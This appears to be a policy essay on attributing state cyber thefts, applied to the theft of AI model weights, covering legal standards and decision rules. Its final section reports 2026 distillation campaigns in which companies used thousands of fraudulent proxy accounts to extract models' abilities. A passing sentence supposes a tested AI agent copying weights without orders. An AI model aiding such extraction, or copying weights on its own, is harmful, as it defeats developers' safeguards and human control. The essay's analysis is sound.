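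FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) named no country. It gave the intruders a neutral label, UNC2452, and described their operational security as some of the best FireEye had seen. They often used separate servers for each victim, mostly rented in the victim's own country, and gave those servers the names of the victim's real computers. One of their programs shared no code with any known malware. They preferred stolen passwords to malware and removed their tools once they had a legitimate way in. This left little evidence for most of the methods that match an intrusion to an older one.

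Politicians were less cautious. On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the Russians were pretty clearly responsible. The next day President Trump suggested on Twitter that it might have been China. On 30 December, in a commentary for the security company Recorded Future titled *SolarWinds Attribution*, Wetzel (2020) called it premature to blame Russia before there was evidence. He warned that an early answer would lead analysts to look only for certain behaviour and suspects.

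The investigating agencies gave their first public view on 5 January 2021. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued with the FBI, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, described the intruder as "likely Russian in origin" and the operation as intelligence gathering. It did not name a Russian agency. If "likely" had its official meaning, the agencies put the probability of Russian origin between 55 and 80%.

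On 15 April, 123 days after FireEye's report, the Biden administration named the SVR. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) said the intelligence agencies had high confidence in the attribution but gave no evidence. Britain supported the finding. The European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*.

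Mandiant's analysts, who had seen the intrusion from the start, took a year longer. In December 2021, Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues still called the intruders "suspected Russian" in *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe*. The company did not merge UNC2452 with APT29 until spring 2022, after it had gathered what Najafi, in *Assembling the Russian Stacking Doll*, calls sufficient evidence.

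The government probably reached its conclusion sooner because it had secret intelligence, although it may also have accepted weaker evidence of a match than Mandiant did. The dates are consistent with either explanation. The United States changed presidents during the 100 days between the two official statements, so that interval does not measure investigation time alone.

### The personnel records that nobody formally accused China of taking

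In 2015 American officials announced a huge theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's staff records. Within weeks they suspected China, but the United States never formally accused it.

OPM had learned of an intruder in March 2014, according to a later report by a House of Representatives committee. It watched the intruder for about two months and then removed them. But OPM missed a second intruder, who had entered with a contractor's password three weeks before the removal. The second intruder copied background investigation files that summer, and personnel records and fingerprints over the following months. OPM discovered this intruder on 15 April 2015, when its staff noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered in the name of Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America.

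The government announced the breach on 4 June. It eventually estimated that the breach affected about 22 million people. The thieves had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. The background files listed people's debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to recruit or blackmail.

On the first day, unnamed officials told newspapers that they suspected Chinese hackers. On 25 June James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China "the leading suspect" at a conference. He also said that you had to "kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

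Clapper's second remark helps explain why no formal accusation followed. The *Washington Post* reported in July that the administration had decided not to blame China publicly, partly because it did not want to reveal how it knew. Officials also regarded the theft as traditional espionage. The United States itself spied for government purposes, and it was trying to persuade other countries to distinguish this from stealing business secrets to enrich companies. In May 2014 it had charged five Chinese officers with stealing such secrets. Accusing China over OPM would have blurred the distinction and invited China to list American operations in reply.

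In September 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying like the OPM hack.

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month, China arrested several people it held responsible for the breach. Its state news agency said in December that the breach was a crime, not a state-sponsored attack. China published no names or evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether those arrested had carried it out or whether they had worked for the state. On Healey's scale, China was describing a state-prohibited attack, while American officials suspected one near the other end.

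In August 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese malware broker, when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. Prosecutors accused him of supplying Sakula, a rare type of malware that security researchers had also linked to the OPM breach. The charges concerned other victims and did not mention OPM. Yu pleaded guilty in 2018, and a judge later sentenced him to time served. Even if his malware was in OPM's network, proof that he sold it would not identify who had used it there.

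Officials later treated the question as settled. In September 2018 John Bolton, the national security adviser, said that the OPM records were now in Beijing. In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr listed the OPM breach among China's thefts of Americans' data. Neither gave a confidence level or named a Chinese agency.

SolarWinds was also espionage, and a reporter on the White House call asked why it deserved a response when the United States spied too. An official answered that the back door had exposed more than 16,000 computer systems, that the intruders could have switched from spying to sabotage instantly, and that private companies bore most of the cost of repairs.

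A theft of weights would fit badly into the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for commercial gain. The theft would look commercial because the victim would be a private company and the file its main product. But a government might want the same model for codebreaking or weapons research. The argument that everybody spies would be strongest if the thief kept the model inside an intelligence service, and much weaker if a domestic AI company then received it.

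### How long governments have taken

Three more cases provide a comparison for these delays. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its emails before the release of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. In early 2021 hackers used previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to break into the systems of tens of thousands of organisations.

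The table counts days from the public disclosure of each breach. The third column gives the first time an American official pointed to a country on the record:

| Case | Disclosure | First official hint | Formal attribution | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 Nov 2014 | None known before the formal attribution | North Korea, 19 Dec 2014 (25 days) | 6 Sept 2018 (1,382 days) |
| OPM | 4 June 2015 | 25 June 2015 (21 days) | None | None known |
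| Equifax | 7 Sept 2017 | None known before the charges | China's army, 10 Feb 2020 (886 days) | 10 Feb 2020 (886 days) |
| SolarWinds | 13 Dec 2020 | 18 Dec 2020 (5 days) | Russia's SVR, 15 April 2021 (123 days) | None known |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 March 2021 | None known before the formal attribution | China's Ministry of State Security, 19 July 2021 (139 days) | 8 July 2025 (1,589 days) |

The median delay to a formal attribution is 139 days if OPM counts as never attributed. The other four cases average 293 days, but Equifax alone accounts for most of that. Charges took two and a half to four and a half years, because prosecutors have to identify individuals and use evidence they can show in court.

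A company can attribute an intrusion much faster than a government can. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the Exchange intrusions on the day it disclosed them, 139 days before the United States and its allies did. As with SolarWinds, however, it is easier to attribute an intrusion to a hacking group than to a specific ministry.

Counting from disclosure also makes attribution look faster than it was. The SVR was named 589 days after the first suspicious activity at SolarWinds, and for the first 466 of those days no victim had publicly reported the operation. OPM took 50 days to tell the public after discovering its intruder.

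In another respect, the figures make governments look slower than they are, because they record when officials spoke publicly rather than when they knew who was responsible. The OPM case has no formal attribution date, although the intelligence director already had a leading suspect after three weeks.

These are famous cases, so 139 days is not a reliable forecast. A larger sample, such as the incidents collected by EuRepoC, a European research database, would still include only publicly reported incidents. Suppose a government investigates ten thefts, solves four within six months and two after three years, and never solves the other four. An observer who studies the published cases after one year will find only the first four and could easily conclude that attribution is quick. The observer would also miss any theft that no one noticed or that a government solved but kept secret.

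### Whether valuable targets make attribution easier

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution is hard for the many small attacks but gets easier as the target becomes more valuable. Victims and governments spend far more investigating a serious attack. Valuable targets also tend to be complicated and well defended, so an attacker needs more preparation and more steps, and has more chances to make a mistake.

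The more actions an intruder takes inside a network, the more likely they are to make a mistake that identifies them. If each action carries an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, an intruder who needs 20 actions has an 18% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰), and one who needs 300 actions has a 95% chance.

The Sony and SolarWinds cases both support Lindsay's argument. The FBI's director said that Sony's attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide behind relays and had connected from addresses that only North Koreans used. The SolarWinds intruders were much more careful, but they still exposed a 15-month operation by registering a phone at a security company. A year later, Jenkins and colleagues described the intruders as fallible and said that investigators were still learning from their mistakes. The United States also assigned its main security and intelligence agencies to the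 case, which it would not do for an ordinary data theft.

The Shadow Brokers are the strongest counterexample. The NSA had strong reasons to find them and some of the best means of doing so, yet they remain officially unnamed after more than ten years. Equifax was also a valuable target, and attributing that breach took nearly two and a half years.

Lindsay's two mechanisms may also not both apply to model weights. The weights are valuable enough to attract a large investigation, but they are not necessarily hard to steal. An engineer who already has permission to read the file needs perhaps a dozen actions to copy it. Two leading developers reportedly have defences that do not reliably stop a state, so a remote intruder may not need many actions either. If AI agents become more careful than human hackers, the chance of an error per action will also fall. In the example above, cutting that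 chance from 1% to 0.1% reduces the risk of at least one error over 300 actions from 95% to 26%.

A large investigation also helps only if somebody notices the theft. Lindsay was mainly concerned with deterring damaging attacks, which a victim can hardly overlook. If a large investigation raises the chance of solving a known theft from 40% to 80%, but the developer notices only half of all thefts, the overall chance of solving a theft is only 40%.

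His argument therefore seems sound for a theft that required a long intrusion and is discovered early. It is much less reassuring about theft by an insider, or about a copy that nobody knows was taken.

### Attribution at the pace of AI

Slow attribution would have mattered little in the OPM case, because the stolen fingerprints and family histories stay useful for decades. A stolen AI model loses its lead much faster. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

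If that gap holds, a thief who takes a newly released model has an advantage over everyone else for about three months. The United States took 123 days to name the SVR. At that pace, attribution would come after the advantage had ended, even if the developer discovered the theft on the day it happened. If the theft went undetected for 15 months, as the activity before the SolarWinds disclosure did, the advantage would end before the investigation began.

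The comparison is rough because Raschka's estimate is based on benchmark scores, and an unreleased model would keep its lead longer. A state might also gain most from the stolen model during those first months, by using it to speed up its own research. Naming the thief late can still help deter future thefts.

Some measures are useful only while the stolen model is ahead of other models, such as cutting off the thief's supply of computing power or warning organisations the thief might attack. Officials would have to decide on these measures using what they knew in the first weeks. In the SolarWinds case, officials' statement of 5 January, 23 days after the disclosure, described the intruder only as "likely Russian in origin".

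## How much proof each response needs

How sure a government needs to be depends on how it intends to respond. In the SolarWinds case, a finding of "likely Russian in origin" was enough for a public statement but would not have been enough for a criminal conviction.

### Standards of proof

An intelligence judgement has no minimum standard of proof. Analysts may report that a government was probably not behind a theft, or that the chances are about even, provided they describe their evidence honestly.

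Sanctions need more proof, though often only a little more. The US Treasury needs "reason to believe" that a person or company meets the criteria for sanctions, and British ministers need "reasonable grounds to suspect" it. The Treasury can rely on secret evidence, and American judges rarely overrule it. EU courts require a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and have annulled sanctions that governments failed to support with evidence.

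A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An American grand jury can indict on probable cause, which is a much lower standard. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring a case only if they expect to win it, but that expectation is never tested in court when the accused are foreign officers who will never stand trial.

No single standard of proof applies to a claim that a state has broken international law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by two Chinese and two European lawyers, describes four levels of proof that international courts have used, from evidence that only raises a presumption to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest accusations. Outside court, the prevailing view is that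 more severe responses should require stronger proof.

| Decision | Usual standard | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence judgement | No minimum | The officials who receive it |
| American sanctions | Reason to believe | A court, though it rarely does |
| American criminal charges | Probable cause | A judge or trial jury |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | The trial judge or an appeal court |
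| Claim of state responsibility | Rises with the severity of the response | An international court, if it has jurisdiction |

The evidence about a theft can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, the United States sanctioned companies linked to Linwei Ding two months after a judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

### When a theft is legally a state's act

*Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides attribution into technical, legal and political aspects. The legal rules come mainly from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments widely accept the articles on attribution as binding customary law, though they are not a treaty. Four of the attribution articles could apply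 to a theft of weights.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services. If an officer in a military hacking unit copies a model on duty, the theft is the state's act, even if the officer's superiors had forbidden it. The commission cites a case in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. By the same reasoning, a state could be legally responsible for what Healey calls a "state-rogue-conducted" theft, in which members of its cyber forces have escaped its control. It would not be responsible for an officer who acted purely as a private thief.

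A government might also say that an AI agent it was testing had copied the weights without orders. This would probably be a poor legal defence under the rule about disobedient officers. But the commission was writing about people and organisations, and Chen and colleagues warn that autonomous systems obscure the human decisions on which responsibility normally depends.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law gives some governmental power. Suppose State A's law authorises a private company to collect foreign intelligence, and the company copies a model as part of that work. State A is responsible, and nobody has to prove that it controlled the theft. If the company steals the model to improve its own chatbot, Article 5 does not apply. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose arrests are acts of the state but whose ticket sales are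 not.

Article 8 matters most for hired hackers and recruited insiders, because it covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A message from a ministry telling a contractor to copy a particular developer's model would be evidence of instructions. Control is harder to prove. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States' heavy subsidies to the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group, and its general influence over them were not enough to make it responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

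Chen and colleagues explain that effective control lasts from the start of an operation to its end and includes the power to make it fail. A ministry officer who chooses the model, supervises the intrusion and can call it off has effective control. A ministry lacks that control if it only pays a contractor a yearly fee, supplies hacking tools and buys whatever the contractor brings back.

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, called overall control. A state meets it by supporting an organised armed group and helping to plan or coordinate its activities, even if it does not direct each operation. Under this test, a ministry that helped to plan a contractor's hacking for the year might be responsible for a theft it had not known about. Chen and colleagues report that some lawyers think overall control suits cyber operations better, because states often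 work through intermediaries. That remains a minority view, and the tribunal devised the test for armed groups, which a hacking company may not resemble.

State ownership is not enough for attribution either. The commission treats a company as separate from its owner unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state used its ownership to bring about the act. If a state-owned AI developer steals a rival's weights, investigators still need evidence that the government was behind it.

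Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges somebody else's act and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that the occupation had become an act of the state. If volunteers stole a model and their government publicly adopted the theft as its own, the state would be responsible.

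A state whose army quietly runs the stolen model is in a better legal position. The commission accepts that a state can adopt an act through its conduct, but the conduct must be clear and unequivocal, and Chen and colleagues say passively benefiting is not enough. Under the articles, therefore, a government that tolerates or encourages a theft, or buys the file afterwards, is usually not responsible for the theft itself, although it may end up with the weights.

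### Whether copying the weights breaks international law

Even if a theft is clearly a state's act, the victim's government has a legal claim only if the theft breached an obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether espionage breaches one.

No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of international lawyers, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method used might. Most of the group thought this held for remotely copied data, however serious the loss. A few thought a sufficiently grave theft, such as one of nuclear launch codes, would violate the victim's sovereignty. On that minority view, stealing a frontier model's weights would violate sovereignty only if the theft were comparably grave.

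The British government's position makes a legal claim difficult. Britain's attorney general set it out in a speech, *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (Wright, 2018). He rejected a specific rule against entering another state's computer networks without its consent. He accepted a rule against coercive intervention in matters such as elections, but someone who secretly copies a company's file coerces nobody. France and the African Union take a broader view of sovereignty, under which a state can violate it simply by breaking into computers on another state's territory.

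Those who consider espionage lawful point out that nearly every state spies and that victims seldom call it a breach of international law. Their opponents reply that states deny their own spying and imprison foreign spies, which they would not do if they accepted spying as lawful. Both observations are accurate, so state practice does not settle the dispute. Stealing for commercial advantage is a little different, because G20 leaders agreed in 2015 that no country should do it by cyber means. But that agreement was a political promise, and breaking it does not by itself give the victim a legal claim.

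The dispute limits how a government may respond. The commission distinguishes retorsion from countermeasures. Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as ending voluntary aid, restricting diplomatic contacts or imposing many kinds of embargo, and a state may use it even if the other state has not broken the law. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, and a state may use one only against a state that has committed a wrongful act.

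Countermeasures must also be proportionate, and they must aim to make the other state stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. The victim's government must normally demand this first and offer to negotiate, although Britain does not accept that it must always give notice when it responds to a covert intrusion. After a weight theft, the government would presumably demand that the thief delete every copy, but it would have little way to check that the thief had done so.

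A state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken view of the facts "acts at its peril", in the commission's words, because its response may itself be illegal. A government that shares Britain's view of espionage could be certain who took the weights and still have no wrongful act to justify countermeasures. But under the same view, it might lawfully enter the thief's network to delete the file, if that did not amount to coercive intervention.

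### Evidence that a government may keep secret

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Britons, Russians and Chinese, agreed that accusations that states committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". According to the text in the Cyber Policy Portal, the group added that an attack's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. That caution is justified because intruders use relay networks.

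In a 2021 report published by the United Nations, a later group asked victims to consider an incident's technical details, scale and wider context, and the results of any consultations with the other state. The group also said that a victim should notify the state whose territory an attack comes from, and that this notice does not itself imply that the state is responsible. A government can therefore send such a notice on fairly weak evidence.

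A state can substantiate a claim without publishing its evidence. Egan (2016), the US State Department's legal adviser, said in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds. Wright took the same position for Britain two years later, and CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre accredited by NATO, reports that many other states have reaffirmed it. Chen and colleagues found no government whose published position treats disclosure as a legal duty. Russia comes closest, saying that states should not publicly blame others without supplying technical evidence.

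The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure can destroy the source. If the Dutch had published pictures from the camera outside Cozy Bear's office while they were still using it, the group would have removed the camera.

The argument against keeping evidence secret is that nobody outside the accusing government can catch its mistakes. The Chinese members of Chen's group argue that accusations without evidence make errors more likely and can lead to unjustified countermeasures. The American legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposes a legal duty to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate an accusation. She also wants many independent bodies, including companies and researchers, to attribute attacks. Banks argues that international law will have little practical value here until states develop accountable ways to attribute intrusions.

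Eichensehr's proposal seems workable for a weight theft when the thief's model is available for testing, because a laboratory can confirm a match without learning any intelligence secrets. It is much harder to apply to the question of who ordered the theft, since the evidence may be a single intercepted conversation.

The lawyers also disagree about evidence that a government obtained illegally, which matters because the best evidence often comes from the attackers' own computers. Chen's Chinese colleagues say such evidence should not support a public accusation, and that a response based on it would be unlawful. The Europeans say the government must answer for how it got the evidence, but that a correct attribution remains valid. In 1949 the ICJ condemned how Britain had gathered evidence in Albanian waters but still relied on it.

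New rules are unlikely soon. In UN talks from 2021 to 2025, some governments wanted to apply existing law, while others, including Russia and China, wanted new binding rules (Gronke and Steinbrecher, *International law*, 2026).

### A rule for deciding when to act

The legal standards limit what a government may do, but they do not determine when acting is worthwhile. A simple rule can help a government decide. Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, W the harm from acting against it if it is innocent, and M the harm from failing to act if it is guilty.

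1. If the government acts, it makes a mistake when the suspect is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W.
2. If the government does nothing, it makes a mistake when the suspect is guilty, so the expected cost is p × M.
3. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when p is greater than W/(W + M).

If acting wrongly does nine times as much harm as wrongly doing nothing, the threshold for acting is 9/10, or 0.9. If it does a quarter as much harm, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

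M should include only the harm that the response would have prevented. Sanctions cannot bring back a copied file, so M should not include the model's whole value. If a response would prevent almost no harm, M is close to zero and the threshold is close to one.

The ratios below are invented, but their order is plausible. A private warning to an innocent government causes some irritation. Sanctions can ruin an innocent company, and a retaliatory cyber operation damages an innocent country and may provoke it to strike back.

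| Response | W compared with M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A quarter | 0.20 |
| Sanctions | Twice | 0.67 |
| Retaliatory cyber operation | Nine times | 0.90 |

In the earlier invented example, investigators were 90% sure that a contractor had copied a developer's weights, 81% sure that State A had received them, and 63% sure that they had gone to State A's security ministry. The victim's government should therefore warn State A privately and sanction the contractor. It should not yet sanction the ministry, because 63% is just short of the required 67%, and it should not yet retaliate against State A.

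If retaliation is legal only when State A ordered the theft, the case for it is even weaker. Investigators thought that the ministry had ordered in advance half of what it received. If the same is true of State A's army, the probability that State A ordered the theft is about 40%.

Official terms for likelihood may be too broad for such decisions. "Likely" guilt could mean a probability on either side of the threshold for sanctions, and "very likely" guilt could mean one on either side of the threshold for retaliation. Officials who want to use the rule should ask analysts for a narrower range.

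Several suspects can also meet a low threshold at once. As many as four states could each have a probability above 0.2 of being the only culprit. Warning all four privately might be reasonable, but a government that publicly accused all four would know that at least three of the accusations were false.

### Escalation, waiting and correction

A guilty state may retaliate too, and the rule leaves out that harm. If E is the expected harm from retaliation by a guilty state, the threshold becomes W/(W + M − E). With W = 9, M = 1 and E = 0.5, it rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. If E is as large as M, the government should not act even when it is certain, because the response would do at least as much harm as it prevents.

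The rule also compares acting now with never acting, although a government can usually wait for more evidence. Suppose officials are 75% sure of a suspect and are considering sanctions, with W at 200 and M at 100. Under the rule, they should act, with an expected loss of 0.25 × 200, or 50. But suppose waiting would reveal the truth and reduce the benefit of sanctions by 40%. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.75 × 40, or 30, so waiting is better.

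In this example, waiting is better until it loses two-thirds of the benefit. If the benefit disappears evenly over the three months for which a stolen model might keep its lead, officials can wait up to two months. The example favors waiting because it assumes that the inquiry will settle the question by a known date, which real inquiries seldom do. If officials expect no useful new evidence, they gain nothing by waiting.

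Finally, a response needs less proof if a mistake can be corrected. If a government can lift mistaken sanctions and compensate the company, W might fall from 200 to 50, which lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33. The commission asks states to choose, as far as possible, countermeasures they can reverse. A cyber operation that destroys data may be impossible to reverse, and an apology may not stop the other side from retaliating.

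### Measures that need no culprit

Much of the urgent work after a theft does not depend on who did it. A developer can replace passwords and keys, close the route the thief used, isolate its other models and warn other developers about the method. It can also test what the stolen model could do without its safeguards, so that hospitals, banks and software companies can prepare for attacks that use it. None of this punishes an innocent state, so W and the threshold are both close to zero.

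Other measures require investigators to identify a machine, a person or a company, but not a government. For example, a hosting company can disconnect the server that received the weights, and a court can order a search of the person who rented it. Only measures aimed at a state, such as expelling its diplomats, restricting its access to computer chips or retaliating against its networks, require a judgement about that state's guilt.

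A developer can replace stolen keys without knowing who took them. Waiting to find out gives the thief time to use them.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Those who favour early action argue that delay rewards the thief, because a stolen model may have lost its lead over other models by the time anyone names the culprit. If a government demands near-certainty before it responds, other states will learn that they can avoid punishment by concealing their thefts well. A government that waits may also lose the support of allies and voters as their attention moves elsewhere.

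The opposing argument is that a false accusation between nuclear powers could do far more harm than a late one. The accused government would know it was innocent and might conclude that the accuser wanted a pretext for an attack. It could not prove that it lacked the weights without opening its secret networks to inspection. If even a small risk of war made W 99 times as large as M, the threshold would be 0.99, which is the top of the range that American analysts call "almost certain".

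Low standards of proof also make false flags more attractive, since a third state would need to plant less evidence to start a quarrel between its rivals. They can also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to refrain from theft if it expects to be punished either way. Suppose a hasty government punishes 80% of guilty suspects and 40% of innocent ones. Stealing then raises a state's risk of punishment by 40 percentage points. If a more cautious government punishes 50% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent, stealing raises the risk by 48 points, so the cautious government deters theft more.

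Different figures would favour speed, and nobody has reliable figures for weight theft. But the case for speed is strongest for steps that a government can withdraw, such as private warnings and temporary sanctions. The danger of war comes mainly from retaliation. Before retaliating, a government could ask the suspected state for an explanation, as the UN experts encouraged in 2021. An innocent state might supply evidence that clears it, though asking would also give a guilty state time to hide the stolen weights.

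## Naming a state in public

Once a government has decided which state took a model's weights, it can announce the finding, tell the accused state privately, or keep the finding secret. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) offers a framework for that choice and advises officials to decide what they would want an announcement to achieve, ideally before any intrusion happens.

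### Whether to speak at all

Egloff and Smeets describe six purposes. The last column applies them to a theft of weights:

| Purpose | How an announcement could help | Fit with a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Setting norms | Marks the conduct as unacceptable | Poor if the accuser also spies, better if a company received the model |
| Coercion | Shames the culprit or prepares the way for sanctions | Might discourage the next theft, but cannot recover the file |
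| Friction | Exposes tools and servers, which the intruder must replace | Good if the thief used rare tools, poor if an insider copied the file |
| Defence | Warns other possible victims | Good, since other developers hold similar files |
| Building a community | Shows that several states see the same threat | Good if allies are considering joint sanctions |
| Credibility | Displays the skill of agencies that normally work in secret | Serves the agencies, whatever the thief took |

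Whether an announcement can achieve its purpose depends on the intelligence behind it, the severity of the incident, relations with the accused state, and what the government can do next. Egloff and Smeets illustrate all four with a Dutch case. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four men from Russia's GRU in a car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Netherlands expelled the men and announced the case in October.

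At a press conference, Dutch officials showed the men's passports, photographs of the equipment, and a receipt for a taxi from the GRU's barracks to a Moscow airport. This gave away almost no intelligence, because the men already knew the Dutch had their belongings. A similar display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU.

The attempted intrusion did little damage, but the organisation was about to identify the poison used against a former Russian officer in England. The Dutch also spent six months recruiting support before the announcement. Within a day of the announcement, 17 states besides the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had backed the accusation.

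Investigators of a weight theft will seldom have evidence this easy to show. The nearest equivalent might be police stopping an engineer at an airport with the weights on a drive. If the proof is an intercepted conversation, the intelligence agency may allow only a private warning.

Egloff and Smeets point out that a government that tolerates an activity for years without speaking out may appear to accept it. But an announcement can also encourage other states to try the same thing. Some analysts think Iran expanded its online influence operations after seeing how much attention Russia's had attracted. A government that announced a weight theft would tell every intelligence service that the developer's defences can fail.

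### Whether naming changes behaviour

There is little evidence that public accusations deter hackers. Columbia SIPA's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), a student research project, examined how nine hacking groups responded to exposure. Exposure generally caused some short-term disruption but did not stop them, and some groups may have become more resilient because they had to rebuild their tools and servers. The two exceptions, the Chinese groups APT1 and APT10, eventually ceased operations after heavy publicity and American criminal charges.

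Even those two cases are ambiguous, because a group that has replaced its tools, servers and habits can look like one that has stopped. Its members may be working under a name that nobody has connected to the old one.

Participants in a workshop described in the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* thought that public statements had an unclear effect on behaviour, and that the effect might be waning. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues, however, that repeated accusations can gradually establish that states disapprove of a certain kind of attack, and uses Iran's 2022 attack on Albania as an example. The student project does not refute this, because it measured what the hackers did next, not what governments came to regard as acceptable. But a norm that takes years to form would not help a developer whose model has just been stolen.

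Friction would not help that developer much either, because losing a few servers matters little to a thief who already has the file. Defence seems the best reason to speak, and technical details usually help defenders more than the name of a state does, though the name can help too. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said network administrators moved faster to fix a flaw when the agency told them a foreign intelligence service was exploiting it.

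### Who speaks, whom they name and what they show

A company can name the state before any government does, without committing a government to a response. A security agency gives the accusation official standing and can address it to the technical staff who need it. If a president or prime minister makes the accusation, the public will expect action. A joint statement by several governments is harder to dismiss as one rival's propaganda, but takes longer to prepare.

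Most of the experience with official accusations comes from the United States. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, compared 164 accusations by four states: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan.

The speaker also has to decide whom to name. Naming a military unit in effect blames its state, while naming a private company leaves open what part the government played. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has published a proposal for a middle course, in which Britain would name the actors, describe the harm they cause and say that it is responding, without making a legal claim against a state. This could suit a weight theft in which investigators are sure which contractor was responsible but not who hired it.

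EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency" about the evidence, which leaves governments wide discretion. Egloff and Smeets describe how a government can publish the intruder's methods that are hardest to observe, so that the intruder abandons them for methods that are easier to watch. The evidence officials publish may therefore not be their most persuasive.

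### The companies accuse their rivals

In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, though nobody alleged that the companies had taken any weights. The accusations are the nearest AI precedent because the accusers had to decide how far to blame China's government for what the companies had done.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three companies. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look unusual for one busy programmer. The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

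| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

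Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

If the descriptions are accurate, this is good evidence of which companies were responsible, and better than most victims of a break-in get. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but its post describes kinds of evidence without reproducing the metadata, addresses or payment records, so outsiders could not check, for example, the match with Moonshot's staff.

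Two other developers reported similar activity that month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. The three accounts support one another, although all three companies compete with the firms they accused.

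Anthropic did not claim that China's government had ordered any of the campaigns. But it used them to argue for American export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. It wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese developers had made the controls look ineffective, but that this progress depended in significant part on copying American models.

### The White House and the security agencies

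On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies. According to PC Gamer, it said the government had information that "foreign entities, principally based in China," were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him as saying the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricks to make the models reveal proprietary information.

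"Principally based in China" describes where the companies are, but the press soon turned it into a claim about the state. ASIS International said in its headline that China itself was running the campaign, and Axios referred to "China-backed actors" in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's headline. Officials who accuse only a company should expect many readers to think they are also accusing its government.

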